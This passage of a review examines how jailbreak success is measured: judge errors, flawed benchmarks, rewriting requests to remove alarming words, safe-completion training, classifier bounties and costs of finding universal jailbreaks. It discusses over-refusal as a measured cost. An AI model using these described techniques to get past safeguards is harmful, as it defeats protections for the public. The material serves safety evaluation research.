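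| Failures wrongly passed (FPR) | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Judge's accuracy | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Reported ASR | 0.46 | 0.60 |

System A looks clearly safer, although the two systems are equally vulnerable. A researcher who checked only the judge's overall accuracy would miss the error, and testing more requests would not reduce it.

Such differences occur in practice. Andriushchenko and colleagues noticed that their judges often mistook Claude 2.1's distinctive way of answering safely for compliance, which rarely happened with other models. In another of their comparisons, a rule-based judge gave an ASR of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A ChatGPT judge reversed the order, giving 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet.

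The judge's mistakes also add up over repeated tries. Suppose a model never gives a harmful answer, but the judge wrongly counts 1% of its refusals as successful attacks. If those errors are independent, the model will have an ASR of about 98% after 392 tries per request.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) looked for this effect in real data. People rated 6,642 answers, mostly from attacks on four open models, that one automatic judge had flagged as harmful. They considered only 1,437 of these answers, or 22%, harmful. Four other automatic judges, tested on an evenly balanced part of the collection, did little better than chance.

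That result is partly due to how the researchers chose the answers. Every answer had already been flagged as a successful attack by one judge, rightly or wrongly, so the collection left out the plain refusals that judges recognise easily. The four judges would look better on a full set of answers. But only flagged answers count towards an ASR, so their quality matters most.

The researchers then multiplied each attack success rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that are really harmful. In one comparison, this correction moved an attack that generates many answers from the highest rate to the lowest. The correction is rough because a request with several flagged answers is more likely to include a real success than a request with one. The researchers recommend collecting several flagged answers per request instead of stopping at the first.

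### Requests that were never harmful

The base requests can be invalid too. Chu and colleagues reported that jailbreaks aimed at forbidden political activities succeeded more than 80% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, despite OpenAI's explicit ban. Chouldechova and colleagues compared the ten requests in that category with the policy OpenAI probably had at the time. Complying clearly broke the policy for one request, was borderline for seven, and was clearly allowed for two.

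Many of these requests asked whether the model could do something, such as write campaign materials, but left out the details it would need. A model that answered "yes" and asked for more information could count as jailbroken. In another category, one supposedly harmful request asked for tips on using adult dating apps.

This also makes it hard to compare rates between kinds of harm. If the requests about adult content are mild and those about crime are extreme, a higher ASR for adult content may show only that the researchers wrote an easier test. (Judges and researchers also disagree about what harm is, which is a separate problem from judges making mistakes.)

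### Small samples and hidden settings

Chouldechova and colleagues concentrate on errors that remain however large the sample is. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) had already listed many sources of noise. Common sets of harmful requests contain only 100 to 500 items, and some studies use as few as 40. If an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 requests, the 95% confidence interval runs from 41.7% to 58.3%, and if it succeeds on 25 of 50, the interval runs from about 36% to 64%. Few papers report these intervals.

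Small technical choices can affect the ASR as much as the attack does. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG on one version of Llama 3.1 with several reasonable set-ups. The ASR ranged from 71% to 85%, depending on details such as the model's numerical precision and the template that marks where the user's message begins. It fell to 47% when they left out the standing instructions. In a test on an older Llama model, mishandling an invisible space character reduced the ASR by 28%.

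Beyer and colleagues also compared two popular judges on more than five million answers. The gap between the judges' rates varied by up to 25% between attacks and up to 24% between models. Researchers often test models with all randomness switched off, which makes results repeatable but doesn't match how real chatbots run. Most papers on defences also leave out over-refusal.

Beyer and colleagues raise several objections to their own argument. Attacks take a lot of computation to run, and a small test lets a university group try an idea quickly. Fifty requests are enough to show that an attack works if it succeeds on nearly all of them. Language is ambiguous, so researchers may never find an objective judge and may have to keep improving the ones they have. Other areas of machine learning, such as image generation, advanced quickly despite flawed measurements.

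These replies are convincing for large effects. An attack that raises the success rate from 2% to 95% has found a real weakness under almost any reasonable set-up, provided the judge does more than check for refusal phrases. The replies are much less convincing when a new method beats an old one by five or ten points, as papers often report.

### Proposed standards

Several groups have since proposed better ways to report the rate. Chouldechova and colleagues ask researchers to define success before measuring it, check that complying with the base requests would meet that definition, and publish the judge's error rates separately for each model and attack. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compares six judging methods and includes the false positive rate among its measures, because false positives inflate an ASR.

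Nguyen and colleagues want every study to send the unmodified requests as many times as the attacked ones, and to plot success against the number of tries. The toolbox *AdversariaLLM* (2025), which Beyer helped develop, makes some of this easier. It runs twelve attacks, records how much computation each one uses and includes tests for over-refusal. The narrower tests that Schwinn and colleagues proposed would also stop a single score from mixing copyright with toxicity.

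The most ambitious attempt at a common standard comes from MLCommons, which develops shared tests for AI. Maple, Yucel and colleagues sent 264 hazardous requests to eight open models, first unmodified and then altered using eleven known attacks. The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. They call the difference, 7.57 percentage points, the resilience gap. Reporting both rates keeps unsafe answers that the model would have given anyway from being attributed to the attack. Three of the models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without it, possibly because they detected the attack or failed to interpret the altered request.

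The judge is the weak point. Maple, Yucel and colleagues checked it against 859 answers labelled by people, and it missed 16.4% of the unsafe answers and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. A judge with those error rates would report a rate of at least 37.9% for any model, even a perfectly safe one, but the benchmark's overall rate under attack was 18.65%. The judge must have flagged safe answers much less often in the benchmark than in the check, so the published error rates can't be used to correct the benchmark's results.

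Maple, Yucel and colleagues say that the absolute rates are imprecise, but consider the judge stable enough to rank models. They acknowledge that the judge's errors may differ between models, as in the example of systems A and B. They also keep the attacks and the judge's instructions secret so that developers can't train against them, but this prevents most outsiders from finding faults like the one Chouldechova and colleagues found in the published requests of Chu and colleagues.

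### A share of goals and a share of conversations

An attack success rate is a share of the harmful goals on a researcher's list, whereas a harm rate from ordinary use is a share of real users' messages or conversations, most of which have no harmful purpose. The 11.08% in the MLCommons benchmark was measured without an attack, but it isn't a harm rate from ordinary use either. Every request was hazardous, and Maple, Yucel and colleagues kept only requests that had drawn an unsafe answer from at least two of twelve models.

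To convert one rate into the other, a company would need to know how people use its model. Let q be the share of messages with a harmful goal, c the chance that such a message gets a harmful answer, and h the chance that any other message does. Then:

Harm rate = q × c + (1 − q) × h

The ASR and c measure different things. Suppose an attack reaches 50% of goals in 100 tries each, and each goal it reaches takes exactly one harmful answer out of the 100. Then c is 0.5 × 0.01, or 0.5%, for people who use the attack this way. If they send one message in 1,000, they add five harmful answers per million messages to the harm rate. If they send one in 100,000, they add one per 20 million. The ASR is 50% in both cases, and it doesn't measure h, the accidents that happen to everyone else.

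The rate of harmful answers in ordinary use can't be converted into an attack success rate either. A company that finds five harmful answers per million messages can't tell from that number how many goals a determined attacker would reach, because its users may never have tried the attack that works.

Chouldechova and colleagues describe how to narrow the gap by drawing the base requests from harmful ones that users have made. The rate would then measure how the system responds to harmful requests in typical use, but it would still leave out users with a harmless purpose.

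*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates the chance that each query in a small test sample produces an unwanted answer, then extrapolates from the riskiest queries to the riskiest one in a much larger set. The paper reports that forecasts for 90,000 queries, based on only 900, came within a factor of ten of the true risk in 86% of the tests on misuse. The forecast measures the risk from the single worst query a model is likely to receive, so it is neither an average harm rate nor an attack success rate. Its accuracy depends on the small sample resembling the queries that people will later send.

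## What counts as harm when an attack succeeds

Success has to be defined before anyone can say whether a judge makes mistakes. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a request for fake news. The model under attack writes a headline about a pizza-powered Tesla, obviously a joke, and notes that it is false. A judge that checks for a list of refusal phrases counts this as a successful attack, because the model didn't refuse. A person might well count it as a failed attack, because the story would fool nobody.

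A judge may check for compliance (did the model do what the request asked?) or for consequence (could the output hurt anybody?). The difference is easy to miss because a plain refusal fails both tests and working instructions for a weapon pass both. It matters for answers in between, such as one in the study where a model agreed to give bomb-making instructions and then supplied a recipe for a sauce.

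### Definitions that nobody wrote down

Wan and colleagues searched major conferences and libraries in June 2025 for papers on red teaming language models, and kept 76 of the 433 they found. Sixty-six of the 76 reported an attack success rate. Only five wrote their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. Another 23 took a definition from earlier work, and 18 left the question to whatever model did the judging. (Some papers did more than one of these things.)

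A researcher who reuses an existing judge also adopts its criteria for harm, which may be minimal. One judge was instructed only to rate harmfulness from 1 to 5. Fourteen papers used word lists. A common list, from the 2023 paper by Zou and colleagues, has 37 phrases that mark an answer as a refusal, including "never" and "is not", so a full set of dangerous instructions would count as a refusal if it contained the word "never".

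To see how much the choice of judge matters, Wan and colleagues had eight judges score identical answers. They used all 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, a dataset that Zou and colleagues had released with their attack, and tested two attacks on two small open models from Meta. The first author also labelled the 1,040 answers from one of the attacks, GCG, by hand. These are the results for GCG:

| Judge | ASR, Llama 2 7B | ASR, Llama 3 8B | Successes missed, out of 48 | Failures counted as successes |
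|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotator | 4.2% | 5.0% | – | – |
| Word list | 6.7% | 6.3% | 7 | 27 |
| Llama Guard 3 (classifier) | 6.7% | 5.8% | 3 | 20 |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% | 21 | 6 |
| OpenAI Moderation (classifier) | 3.5% | 7.7% | 35 | 45 |
| GPT-4o, scale, no stated criteria | 4.6% | 4.6% | 16 | 16 |
| GPT-4o, yes or no, no stated criteria | 4.4% | 5.2% | 10 | 12 |
| GPT-4o, scale, stated criteria | 6.3% | 6.2% | 7 | 24 |
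| GPT-4o, yes or no, stated criteria | 4.4% | 4.6% | 9 | 8 |

The automatic rates range from 1.9% to 7.7%, or from 10 to 40 of 520 answers. All eight judges agreed on 928 of the 1,040 answers, rejecting 918 of them. They split on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 answers that the annotator counted as successes.

Two judges disagreed about which model was weaker. The HarmBench classifier rated Llama 2 more than twice as vulnerable as Llama 3, while OpenAI's moderation tool rated it less than half as vulnerable. Only the second gap remained statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. The HarmBench classifier missed 16 of the 26 successes against Llama 3, and 14 of those 16 were answers to requests for misinformation, such as fake reviews, so it may use a stricter definition of harm. OpenAI's tool, which reads the answer without the request, wrongly flagged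 32 answers from Llama 3 that look like refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or weapons. The rates alone don't show whether a gap between two judges comes from different standards or from errors.

Even with one judge and one definition, the researcher has to choose a cutoff. Counting every answer that GPT-4o scored 3 or more out of 5 gave a rate of 4.6%, while counting only the 5s, as some papers do, gave 1.3% from the same scores.

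The annotator's own rule judged some answers by compliance and others by consequence, depending on how serious the request was. For weapons or hacking, an answer counted if it gave steps towards the goal, even if the steps wouldn't work. For fake news or insults, the text had to be capable of causing harm, so obvious jokes didn't count. This is a sensible compromise, but the resulting rate measures a mix of obedience and danger. Judging consequences also requires knowledge of the subject. Someone who can program can tell whether code would run, but may find an invented claim about an unfamiliar country plausible.

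The study is limited because its human labels come from one person, who wrote the rule after a pilot round, and its requests come from one English dataset. The review covers only papers described as red teaming, so it misses company reports and many jailbreak studies. The definition of harm also mattered much less when the difference between attacks was large. All eight judges scored the other attack, which alters the model itself, at least 58 percentage points higher than GCG.

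### Opposite standards in HarmBench and StrongREJECT

Two benchmarks from early 2024 were meant to set a common standard for when an attack succeeds, but their standards were nearly opposite. In *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024), an attack succeeds if the model does what was asked or clearly tries to. Malicious code counts even if it contains errors, because the benchmark is meant to measure a model's safeguards separately from its ability. If only working code counted, a model too weak to write any would appear to have strong safeguards.

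HarmBench applies the other standard to 100 requests to reproduce copyrighted text, using a program to check whether the text appears in the answer. The largest models had higher attack success rates on these requests, but on the rest, size made no difference within a family of models. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that the smaller models couldn't recite the text.

Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, wanted to measure how much an answer helps the attacker. They had tried to reproduce a published claim that one jailbreak succeeded 43% of the time on GPT-4. The paper that made this claim printed the opening of what looked like instructions for a bomb. But the complete answers that Souly and colleagues read were generally vacuous or incoherent, with nothing usable about explosives.

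Their scoring rule gives a refusal zero and grades everything else:

Score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

Here "refused" is 1 or 0. A language model rates how specific and how convincing the answer is, each on a five-point scale converted to run from 0 to 1. An answer rated 0.5 for specificity and 1 for convincingness scores 0.75. An answer that contains only enthusiastic agreement scores 0, the same as a refusal.

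Souly and colleagues compared nine automatic judges with five paid raters on 1,361 answers. The judge based on a word list overstated success by an average of 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1. It also ranked the jailbreaks partly in reverse, placing some above others that people found more effective. The HarmBench classifier's average error against the human ratings was 0.09, close to StrongREJECT's 0.08. The two standards may therefore differ less in practice than their definitions suggest, at least for the answers in that sample.

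The word list did so badly because many jailbreaks make a model less competent as well as more willing. Souly and colleagues tested this by applying 37 jailbreaks to harmful requests for Dolphin, a model that would have answered anyway because its safety training had been removed. They also applied them to harmless multiple-choice questions for GPT-4o. In both tests, the jailbreaks that were best at preventing refusals tended to produce the worst answers. There were exceptions, and an attacker who tried all 37 and kept the best answer to each request would have averaged a score of at least 0.95 on each of three ordinary models.

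Later work supports grading an answer in parts. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* ran six judging methods on the same underlying language model, and their agreement with human labels still differed substantially. The two strongest methods, one of them StrongREJECT, don't rely on a single overall verdict.

Even a perfect StrongREJECT score is weak evidence of danger. Souly and colleagues chose requests that a person with internet access could answer well within an hour, partly so that researchers could publish the answers safely. An answer can therefore be specific, convincing and harmful in content without giving the attacker any uplift, meaning help beyond what existing tools provide. For HarmBench, Mazeika and colleagues tried to include requests that a search engine couldn't satisfy. In a small check, one of them found answers on Google for 10 of 20 AdvBench requests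 and for none of 20 HarmBench requests that came with detailed background material.

### Tests that reward recognising words

AdvBench was the most reused dataset in the papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, but many of its 520 requests are near-duplicates. Souly and colleagues counted 24 that ask for bomb-making instructions. Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Intent Laundering*, removed the near-duplicates and had 207 requests left. Wan and colleagues used all 520, so their test covered fewer distinct goals than requests.

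Golchin and Wetter were more concerned about the wording of the requests. AdvBench and HarmBench are full of phrases that make malicious intent obvious, such as "steal confidential information" and "without getting caught". To test how much these phrases affected the results, they had GPT-5.1 rewrite the requests without them while keeping the goal and the details, then sent both versions to ten models. An answer to a rewritten request counted as a success only if GPT-5.1, also the judge, rated it both unsafe and practical.

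| Dataset | Mean ASR, original wording | Mean ASR, rewritten once |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 3.86% | 87.54% |
| HarmBench | 10.55% | 79.10% |
| StrongREJECT | 3.54% | 88.06% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash gave no unsafe answers to the original AdvBench requests, tying GPT-4o as the safest of the ten models. When the requests were rewritten in calmer language with the same goals, 95.65% of its answers were unsafe, the highest rate of the ten. A buyer who compared the models on the original dataset would have learned very little about how they handle the rewritten requests.

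Besides changing the wording, the rewriting moved requests out of the real world, for instance into a game, so some of the increase may come from the fictional setting. The same model rewrote the requests and judged the answers. Golchin and Wetter compared its judgments with the majority view of three experts on 100 answers, and it agreed with the majority on 90% of them for safety and 94% for practicality. This is good support for the general pattern, though the sample was small.

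Golchin and Wetter conclude that refusals depend largely on alarming words, and that the datasets therefore overestimate safety. The first conclusion is well supported, with the caveat about fiction. But a model that answers a rewritten request may also have less reason to suspect the user, because the alarming words that were removed were much of the evidence of bad intent. Some of the failures therefore reflect a limit on what anyone could infer from a single message.

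They also say that real attackers rarely use such overt language, but they present no records of real misuse as evidence. OpenAI's research on ChatGPT, described at the end of this section, found requests with stated or strongly implied harmful intent in ordinary traffic. So the original datasets probably resemble what some careless people type, but they are a poor guide to what people type when they take the trouble to rephrase.

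A developer can do well on such a test by training a model to react to particular words, but the model would then also refuse someone who asks how to kill a frozen computer program. According to Golchin and Wetter, Claude Sonnet 3.7 had a reputation for refusing harmless requests, yet the success rate of AdvBench attacks against it rose from 2.42% to 79.71% after the rewriting.

### The argument over bomb instructions

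Researchers have argued over whether jailbreaks matter, usually using the example of asking a chatbot how to build a bomb. Qi and colleagues wrote in 2024 that critics consider a jailbroken model's instructions naive and impractical, and argue that a jailbreak poses no practical danger if its output is useless.

Qi and colleagues largely granted the first premise, calling the hazards from jailbroken models of the time "moderate". They rejected the second because they define security as protecting the refusal itself, regardless of how useful the refused text would be. They argued that researchers should study this property separately from harm, because future models will be more powerful and their answers more dangerous.

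The critics' first premise was a fair description of many early jailbreaks. Souly and colleagues found that several jailbreaks with high success rates produced empty answers. But the premise was already too broad in 2024. An attacker who picked the most effective of Souly and colleagues' 37 jailbreaks for each request would nearly always have got a specific and convincing answer, though the requests were easy ones.

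By 2026, the claim that jailbroken models produce only nonsense no longer holds in general. Golchin and Wetter examined unsafe answers from models such as Gemini 3 Pro, and their judge rated more than 95% of them practical for every model and dataset. OpenAI's researchers gave o3, a model from early 2025, 620 prompts related to biological risk. Of the answers they classed as unsafe, a grading model rated 42.7% moderately or highly harmful. These are ratings of text, and nobody tested whether the instructions worked. Still, they are evidence against the claim, and stronger models have come out since.

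An attack that gets a useless answer does no harm today, but it is a useful warning if the company will put the same safeguard on a more capable model next year. This assumes that lessons from one model carry over to the next, and the evidence for that is mixed. Souly and colleagues found that the strings GCG adds to prompts still worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo but not on GPT-4o or Llama 3.1 70B, possibly because developers had trained the newer models against them. Methods of testing, such as adaptive attacks, stay useful for longer than particular attacks do.

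Under the safeguard-integrity argument, every broken rule also counts the same. The MaliciousInstruct dataset includes a request for ideas about using cannabis edibles, which are legal in many places, and GPT-4 answers it readily. If the developer never made a rule against such answers, GPT-4's answer breaks no safeguard. If there is a rule but it protects nobody, breaking it matters only to people who study safeguards. Safeguard integrity is a good reason to count compliance, as HarmBench does, but not to treat the resulting rate as a measure of danger.

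On balance, the critics' conclusion has become much less convincing, mainly because their first premise has. In 2024, Qi and colleagues needed the integrity argument to explain why failures with modest consequences were worth studying. Models are now more capable, so researchers can often justify studying failures by their consequences alone.

### What refusing costs

A chatbot that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero, so some researchers also test for over-refusal by sending harmless requests that resemble harmful ones and counting how many the model declines. *XSTest*, a test suite that Röttger and colleagues published in 2024, measures this "exaggerated safety". The two rates should be read together because a developer can usually improve either one by making the other worse.

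Requests with both good and bad uses are the hardest to classify, and Mazeika and colleagues removed them from HarmBench as far as they could. A request for an encryption function, for example, might come from a developer of security software or from someone writing ransomware, and few companies would want their model to refuse it. Removing such requests makes success easier to define, but it also excludes the cases where a wrong refusal does the most harm.

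OpenAI changed its approach to these cases with GPT-5. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) explains the change with two prompts that ask for the same technical details about setting off a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. The first reads like an engineering exercise, and o3 answered it with figures and a list of parts. The second opens with "Tell me how", and o3 refused. OpenAI had trained o3 to judge the user's intent, which it inferred from the phrasing.

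For GPT-5 the researchers trained the model to judge its own output instead. During reinforcement learning, each answer to a safety-related prompt receives a reward:

Reward = helpfulness × safety

Helpfulness and safety are each scored from 0 to 1. In an invented example, a complete answer to a dangerous question scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, a bare refusal scores 0.1 and 1, and a general explanation with safer alternatives scores 0.6 and 1. The rewards are 0, 0.1 and 0.6, so the model learns to give the safe partial answer, which OpenAI calls a safe-completion.

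OpenAI rewrote its policy on illicit behaviour to focus on whether an answer would "materially lower the barrier to harmful action", rather than whether the prompt sought advice or instructions for wrongdoing. A model may describe in broad terms how car thieves work, for example, but may not give a targeted plan. Explicit intent still matters. If a user says they want to blow up a building, the model should refuse to give even general information.

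To test the change, Yuan and colleagues took about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT's traffic and collected four answers to each from every model. A grading model marked each answer safe or unsafe under OpenAI's policies, and rated the safe ones for helpfulness from 1 to 4. GPT-5 gave safe answers more often than o3, by 9 percentage points on prompts with unclear intent and 10 points on malicious ones. Its safe answers were also rated more helpful in every group of prompts.

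GPT-5 differs from o3 in many other ways, so the researchers also trained two versions of a smaller model that differed only in their safety training. The version trained on safe-completions was safer on prompts with unclear intent and about equally safe on the rest. It scored more than a point higher on helpfulness for malicious prompts, largely because it offered warnings and alternatives where the other version refused. Human reviewers, who didn't see OpenAI's policies, rated about the same share of answers safe for both versions (90% and 87%) and more often found the safe-completions version more helpful.

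The researchers also measured how harmful the remaining unsafe answers were, which a yes-or-no success rate doesn't measure. On the 620 biological prompts, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. The set included harmless questions that looked dangerous, so a model could not score well on helpfulness by refusing every prompt.

Other researchers have since taken up explained and constructive answers, in what *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes as a growing body of work. *ALTSTEER*'s own method keeps the boundary between answering and refusing, but is meant to make the refusals more useful.

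The choice of judge matters even more when models give safe partial answers. A judge that only checks for a list of refusal phrases would count a general explanation without one as a successful attack, even though the developer wanted that kind of answer. A graded method such as StrongREJECT's handles this case better, because an answer without specifics gets a low score.

The results for GPT-5 come from the company that built it, and they describe ordinary traffic, not attempts to defeat the new training. An attacker who knows the model gives partial answers could ask for many of them and combine them, and a test that scores each answer separately would not detect this.

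## Measuring what misuse costs and what it gains

Testing only whether someone can break a chatbot's safeguards no longer separates strong safeguards from weak ones, because someone nearly always can. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported on two years of tests in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025). Its testers had found a universal jailbreak, meaning one method that works across many harmful requests, for every system they attacked. In *AILuminate Security*, Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025) quote a draft international standard, which states that jailbreaks "cannot be prevented entirely", though developers can make them rarer and less harmful.

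Some developers and institutes now rate safeguards by how much effort an attacker needs to get past them, much as safe makers rate a safe by how many minutes a burglar with good tools needs to open it.

### Ten minutes and seven hours

The institute measured how long expert red teamers took to find a universal jailbreak for each of two leading systems released six months apart. The jailbreak had to make the system comply with most of a set of requests about biological misuse. The experts needed 10 minutes for the first system, because it still had a publicly known weakness. The second took them more than seven hours and a new method, or roughly 40 times the effort. A test that recorded only whether a jailbreak existed would have given both systems the same result.

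The 40-fold gap comes from comparing only two systems on one of the most heavily defended topics. On other topics, the institute's experts often broke the same model much faster, and basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some recent systems. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were also quick to break, because users can easily remove their refusal training and switch off any filters.

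In data from a public attack competition, more capable models were not reliably harder to break, and differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness. The UK AI Security Institute attributes most of the difference between systems to how much work companies put into their defences. It also warns that a model's compliance with a harmful request doesn't show whether its answer is accurate or whether a novice could use it.

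### Prizes for breaking a filter

Companies have long run bug bounties, in which they pay outsiders who report flaws in their software. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) used one to test a safeguard at Anthropic. Their threat model was a person without scientific training who wants help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Such a person can't tell right answers from wrong ones and needs detailed help with nearly every step. A jailbreak that works on only a few questions would therefore help them little, but a universal jailbreak, which works across many questions, could be dangerous.

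The safeguard uses two classifiers. One screens the user's input, and the other checks the model's answer as it is generated and can stop it partway. The researchers wrote a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden topics. It allowed explaining high-school chemistry, for example, but not acquiring restricted chemicals. A language model then generated training examples of both kinds.

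Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. They had to get answers to ten forbidden questions. A grading model compared each answer with a list of expected points and with what an unguarded model would have said. Nobody got answers to all ten questions with even half as much detail as the unguarded model's. When the researchers required a level of detail similar to the unguarded model's, nobody got more than six answers. Sharma and colleagues estimated the total effort from usage logs at 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417.

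A safeguard also has drawbacks for people who aren't misusing the model. The prototype refused far too many harmless requests for a public product, so the researchers built a second version. It raised refusals in real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%. In automated tests it blocked more than 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone. But the people who spent thousands of hours trying to break the safeguard had attacked the prototype. In 2025 Anthropic had shown that the prototype was hard to break and that the second version was practical to run, but it had not yet shown both for the same system.

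Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) took up that problem in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. They had people attack a filter of the 2025 design, set to refuse only 0.1% of a public collection of chats. The attackers found four universal jailbreaks, which they reported took an average of 27 hours each. The researchers then tried an "exchange classifier", which judges an answer together with the question that led to it. They followed this with a two-stage version that needs less computation, in which a small classifier reads everything and passes about 10% of it to a larger one. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got more than five of eight forbidden questions answered with half the detail an unguarded model would give.

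| Safeguard | Messages from attackers | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 |

The rate halved, but the counts are small. If the first two safeguards had been equally easy to break, attackers would still have found two or fewer vulnerabilities in the exchange classifier about a quarter of the time. Attackers testing the two-stage version also had different questions and a different payment scheme.

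The final system adds small classifiers that read the model's internal calculations. These need almost no extra computing because the model performs those calculations anyway. The system refused 0.05% of real traffic and used one-fortieth as much computing as the exchange classifier. On a service with ten million requests a day, that is about 5,000 refusals, while the 2025 version would have added 38,000. In more than 1,700 hours of attacks, nobody found a universal jailbreak. This is better evidence than the 2025 result because the system tested was practical for Anthropic to run.

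Average discovery time can mislead because it covers only the people who succeeded. If one person finds a jailbreak in 27 hours and nine others give up after 100 hours each, the average is 27 hours, but the group spent 927 hours on one success. A bounty in which nobody wins is also weaker evidence than it looks. Nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage version, but Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

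### From $58 to more than $14,000

For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research nonprofit FAR.AI built a toolkit that automatically combines known jailbreak techniques, and sent several hundred thousand prompts to four leading models of July 2026. It calculated how many dollars an attacker with the toolkit would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, defined as one that succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain.

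Finding a universal jailbreak, an attack that worked in every domain tested, cost $58 for Grok 4.5 and less than $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Finding an attack on Grok 4.5 for the cyber domain alone cost $24. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one with the same method would cost more than $14,000.

Every model is tested with the same toolkit, so these prices are easier to compare than hours from different groups of experts. But they apply only to that toolkit. FAR.AI held some attacks back and assumed the attacker would make little effort. For some models, an expert who learned from earlier results found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks.

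### The same prompts with and without an attack

MLCommons, the group behind the jailbreak benchmark described earlier, keeps the attacker's effort fixed and measures the damage. For version 0.5, Goel and colleagues sent 1,200 hazardous prompts to 39 open-weight models, first unchanged and then altered by a set of known attacks. The same judge marked every answer as safe or unsafe. The resilience gap is again the difference between the two results, here the drop in the share of safe answers. This is an invented example with 100 prompts and four attacks:

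| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Safe answers, no attack | 90 | 75 |
| Safe answers, attack 1 | 88 | 72 |
| Safe answers, attack 2 | 85 | 71 |
| Safe answers, attack 3 | 80 | 69 |
| Safe answers, attack 4 | 27 | 68 |
| Average under attack | 70 | 70 |
| Resilience gap | 20 points | 5 points |

The first row measures safety under the accident framing, and the attack rows measure it under the attacker-centred framing. Model Y has the smaller gap, partly because it was less safe without attacks. A person who asks a hazardous question without using an attack is safer with Model X. An attacker who knows about attack 4 gets 73 unsafe answers from Model X and only 32 from Model Y, even though the models' averages are equal. MLCommons reports both scores and the gap, and a buyer needs all three. Each attack also needs its own result, because adding weak attacks to the set makes every model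 look more resilient.

In the real test, attacks lowered the share of safe answers by about 20 points, from 79.89% to 60.07%. All 39 models did worse, and 35 dropped at least one grade on the benchmark's five-grade scale. The drop was smaller in version 1.0, but the models, attacks and judging were different, so this doesn't mean that models had improved.

The judge's errors may account for part of the 20-point gap. In a check with attacked prompts, the judge missed 17.1% of unsafe answers and wrongly flagged 29.7% of safe ones. Its false alarm rate must have been lower in the run without attacks, because it rated only 20.1% of all answers unsafe there. If the rate was higher on attacked prompts, some of the gap comes from the judge.

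Goel and colleagues say that the grades do not measure risk, because an attacker needs to succeed only once. Other organisations now also combine the two framings. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (December 2026) introduced an index that covers how well models refuse harmful requests, answer harmless ones and resist common attacks.

### What the attacker gains

Someone who spends seven hours on a jailbreak gains very little if a library book contains the same information. Kapoor and colleagues made this argument about open-weight models in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) and asked researchers to measure marginal risk, meaning how much a model adds to the risk of deliberate misuse beyond closed models or older tools such as web search.

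They set out six steps, which *Sociotechnical Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Information Access* (2024) traces to threat identification in cybersecurity. Take a criminal who sends emails that imitate a bank, as an illustration:

1. Identify the threat. The criminal wants passwords and can send a million emails.
2. Estimate the existing risk. Criminals already write such emails without a model.
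3. Consider existing defences, such as spam filters and banks' login checks.
4. Look for evidence of marginal risk. Do more people fall for emails that the model wrote?
5. Ask how hard it would be to defend against the added risk.
6. State the assumptions and what remains uncertain.

Researchers can't answer any of these questions with an attack success rate, because a model may write every email the criminal asks for without helping to fool one more customer. Kapoor and colleagues found that earlier studies had disagreed partly because each covered different steps. Kapoor's team also judged the evidence of marginal risk to be weak for several kinds of misuse, and the risk itself to be low for some, such as automated searches for software flaws.

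That judgement is now dated. In early 2024 the best models completed just over 10% of the UK AI Security Institute's apprentice-level cyber tasks. By late 2025 they completed half of them, and one model had completed tasks that usually require ten years' experience. Kapoor and colleagues had themselves expected marginal risk to change as models and defences improved.

Uplift studies provide evidence for the fourth step. They compare people given a model with people given only existing tools. The institute asked people without a scientific background to write step-by-step laboratory instructions for a virology task. The odds of writing feasible instructions were 4.7 times as high for those with a leading model as for those with only the internet. The confidence interval ran from 2.8 to 7.9, so the effect is very unlikely to be due to chance.

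Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so the practical gain depends on the success rate without the model. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, 4.7 times the odds would mean that about 54% succeeded with the model. If only 2% had succeeded, the same increase in odds would mean about 9%.

Writing instructions is also easier than following them. The institute reports that novices with a model could succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and that those who used it more succeeded more often. The second finding is weaker evidence of uplift, because the heavier users may have been more determined.

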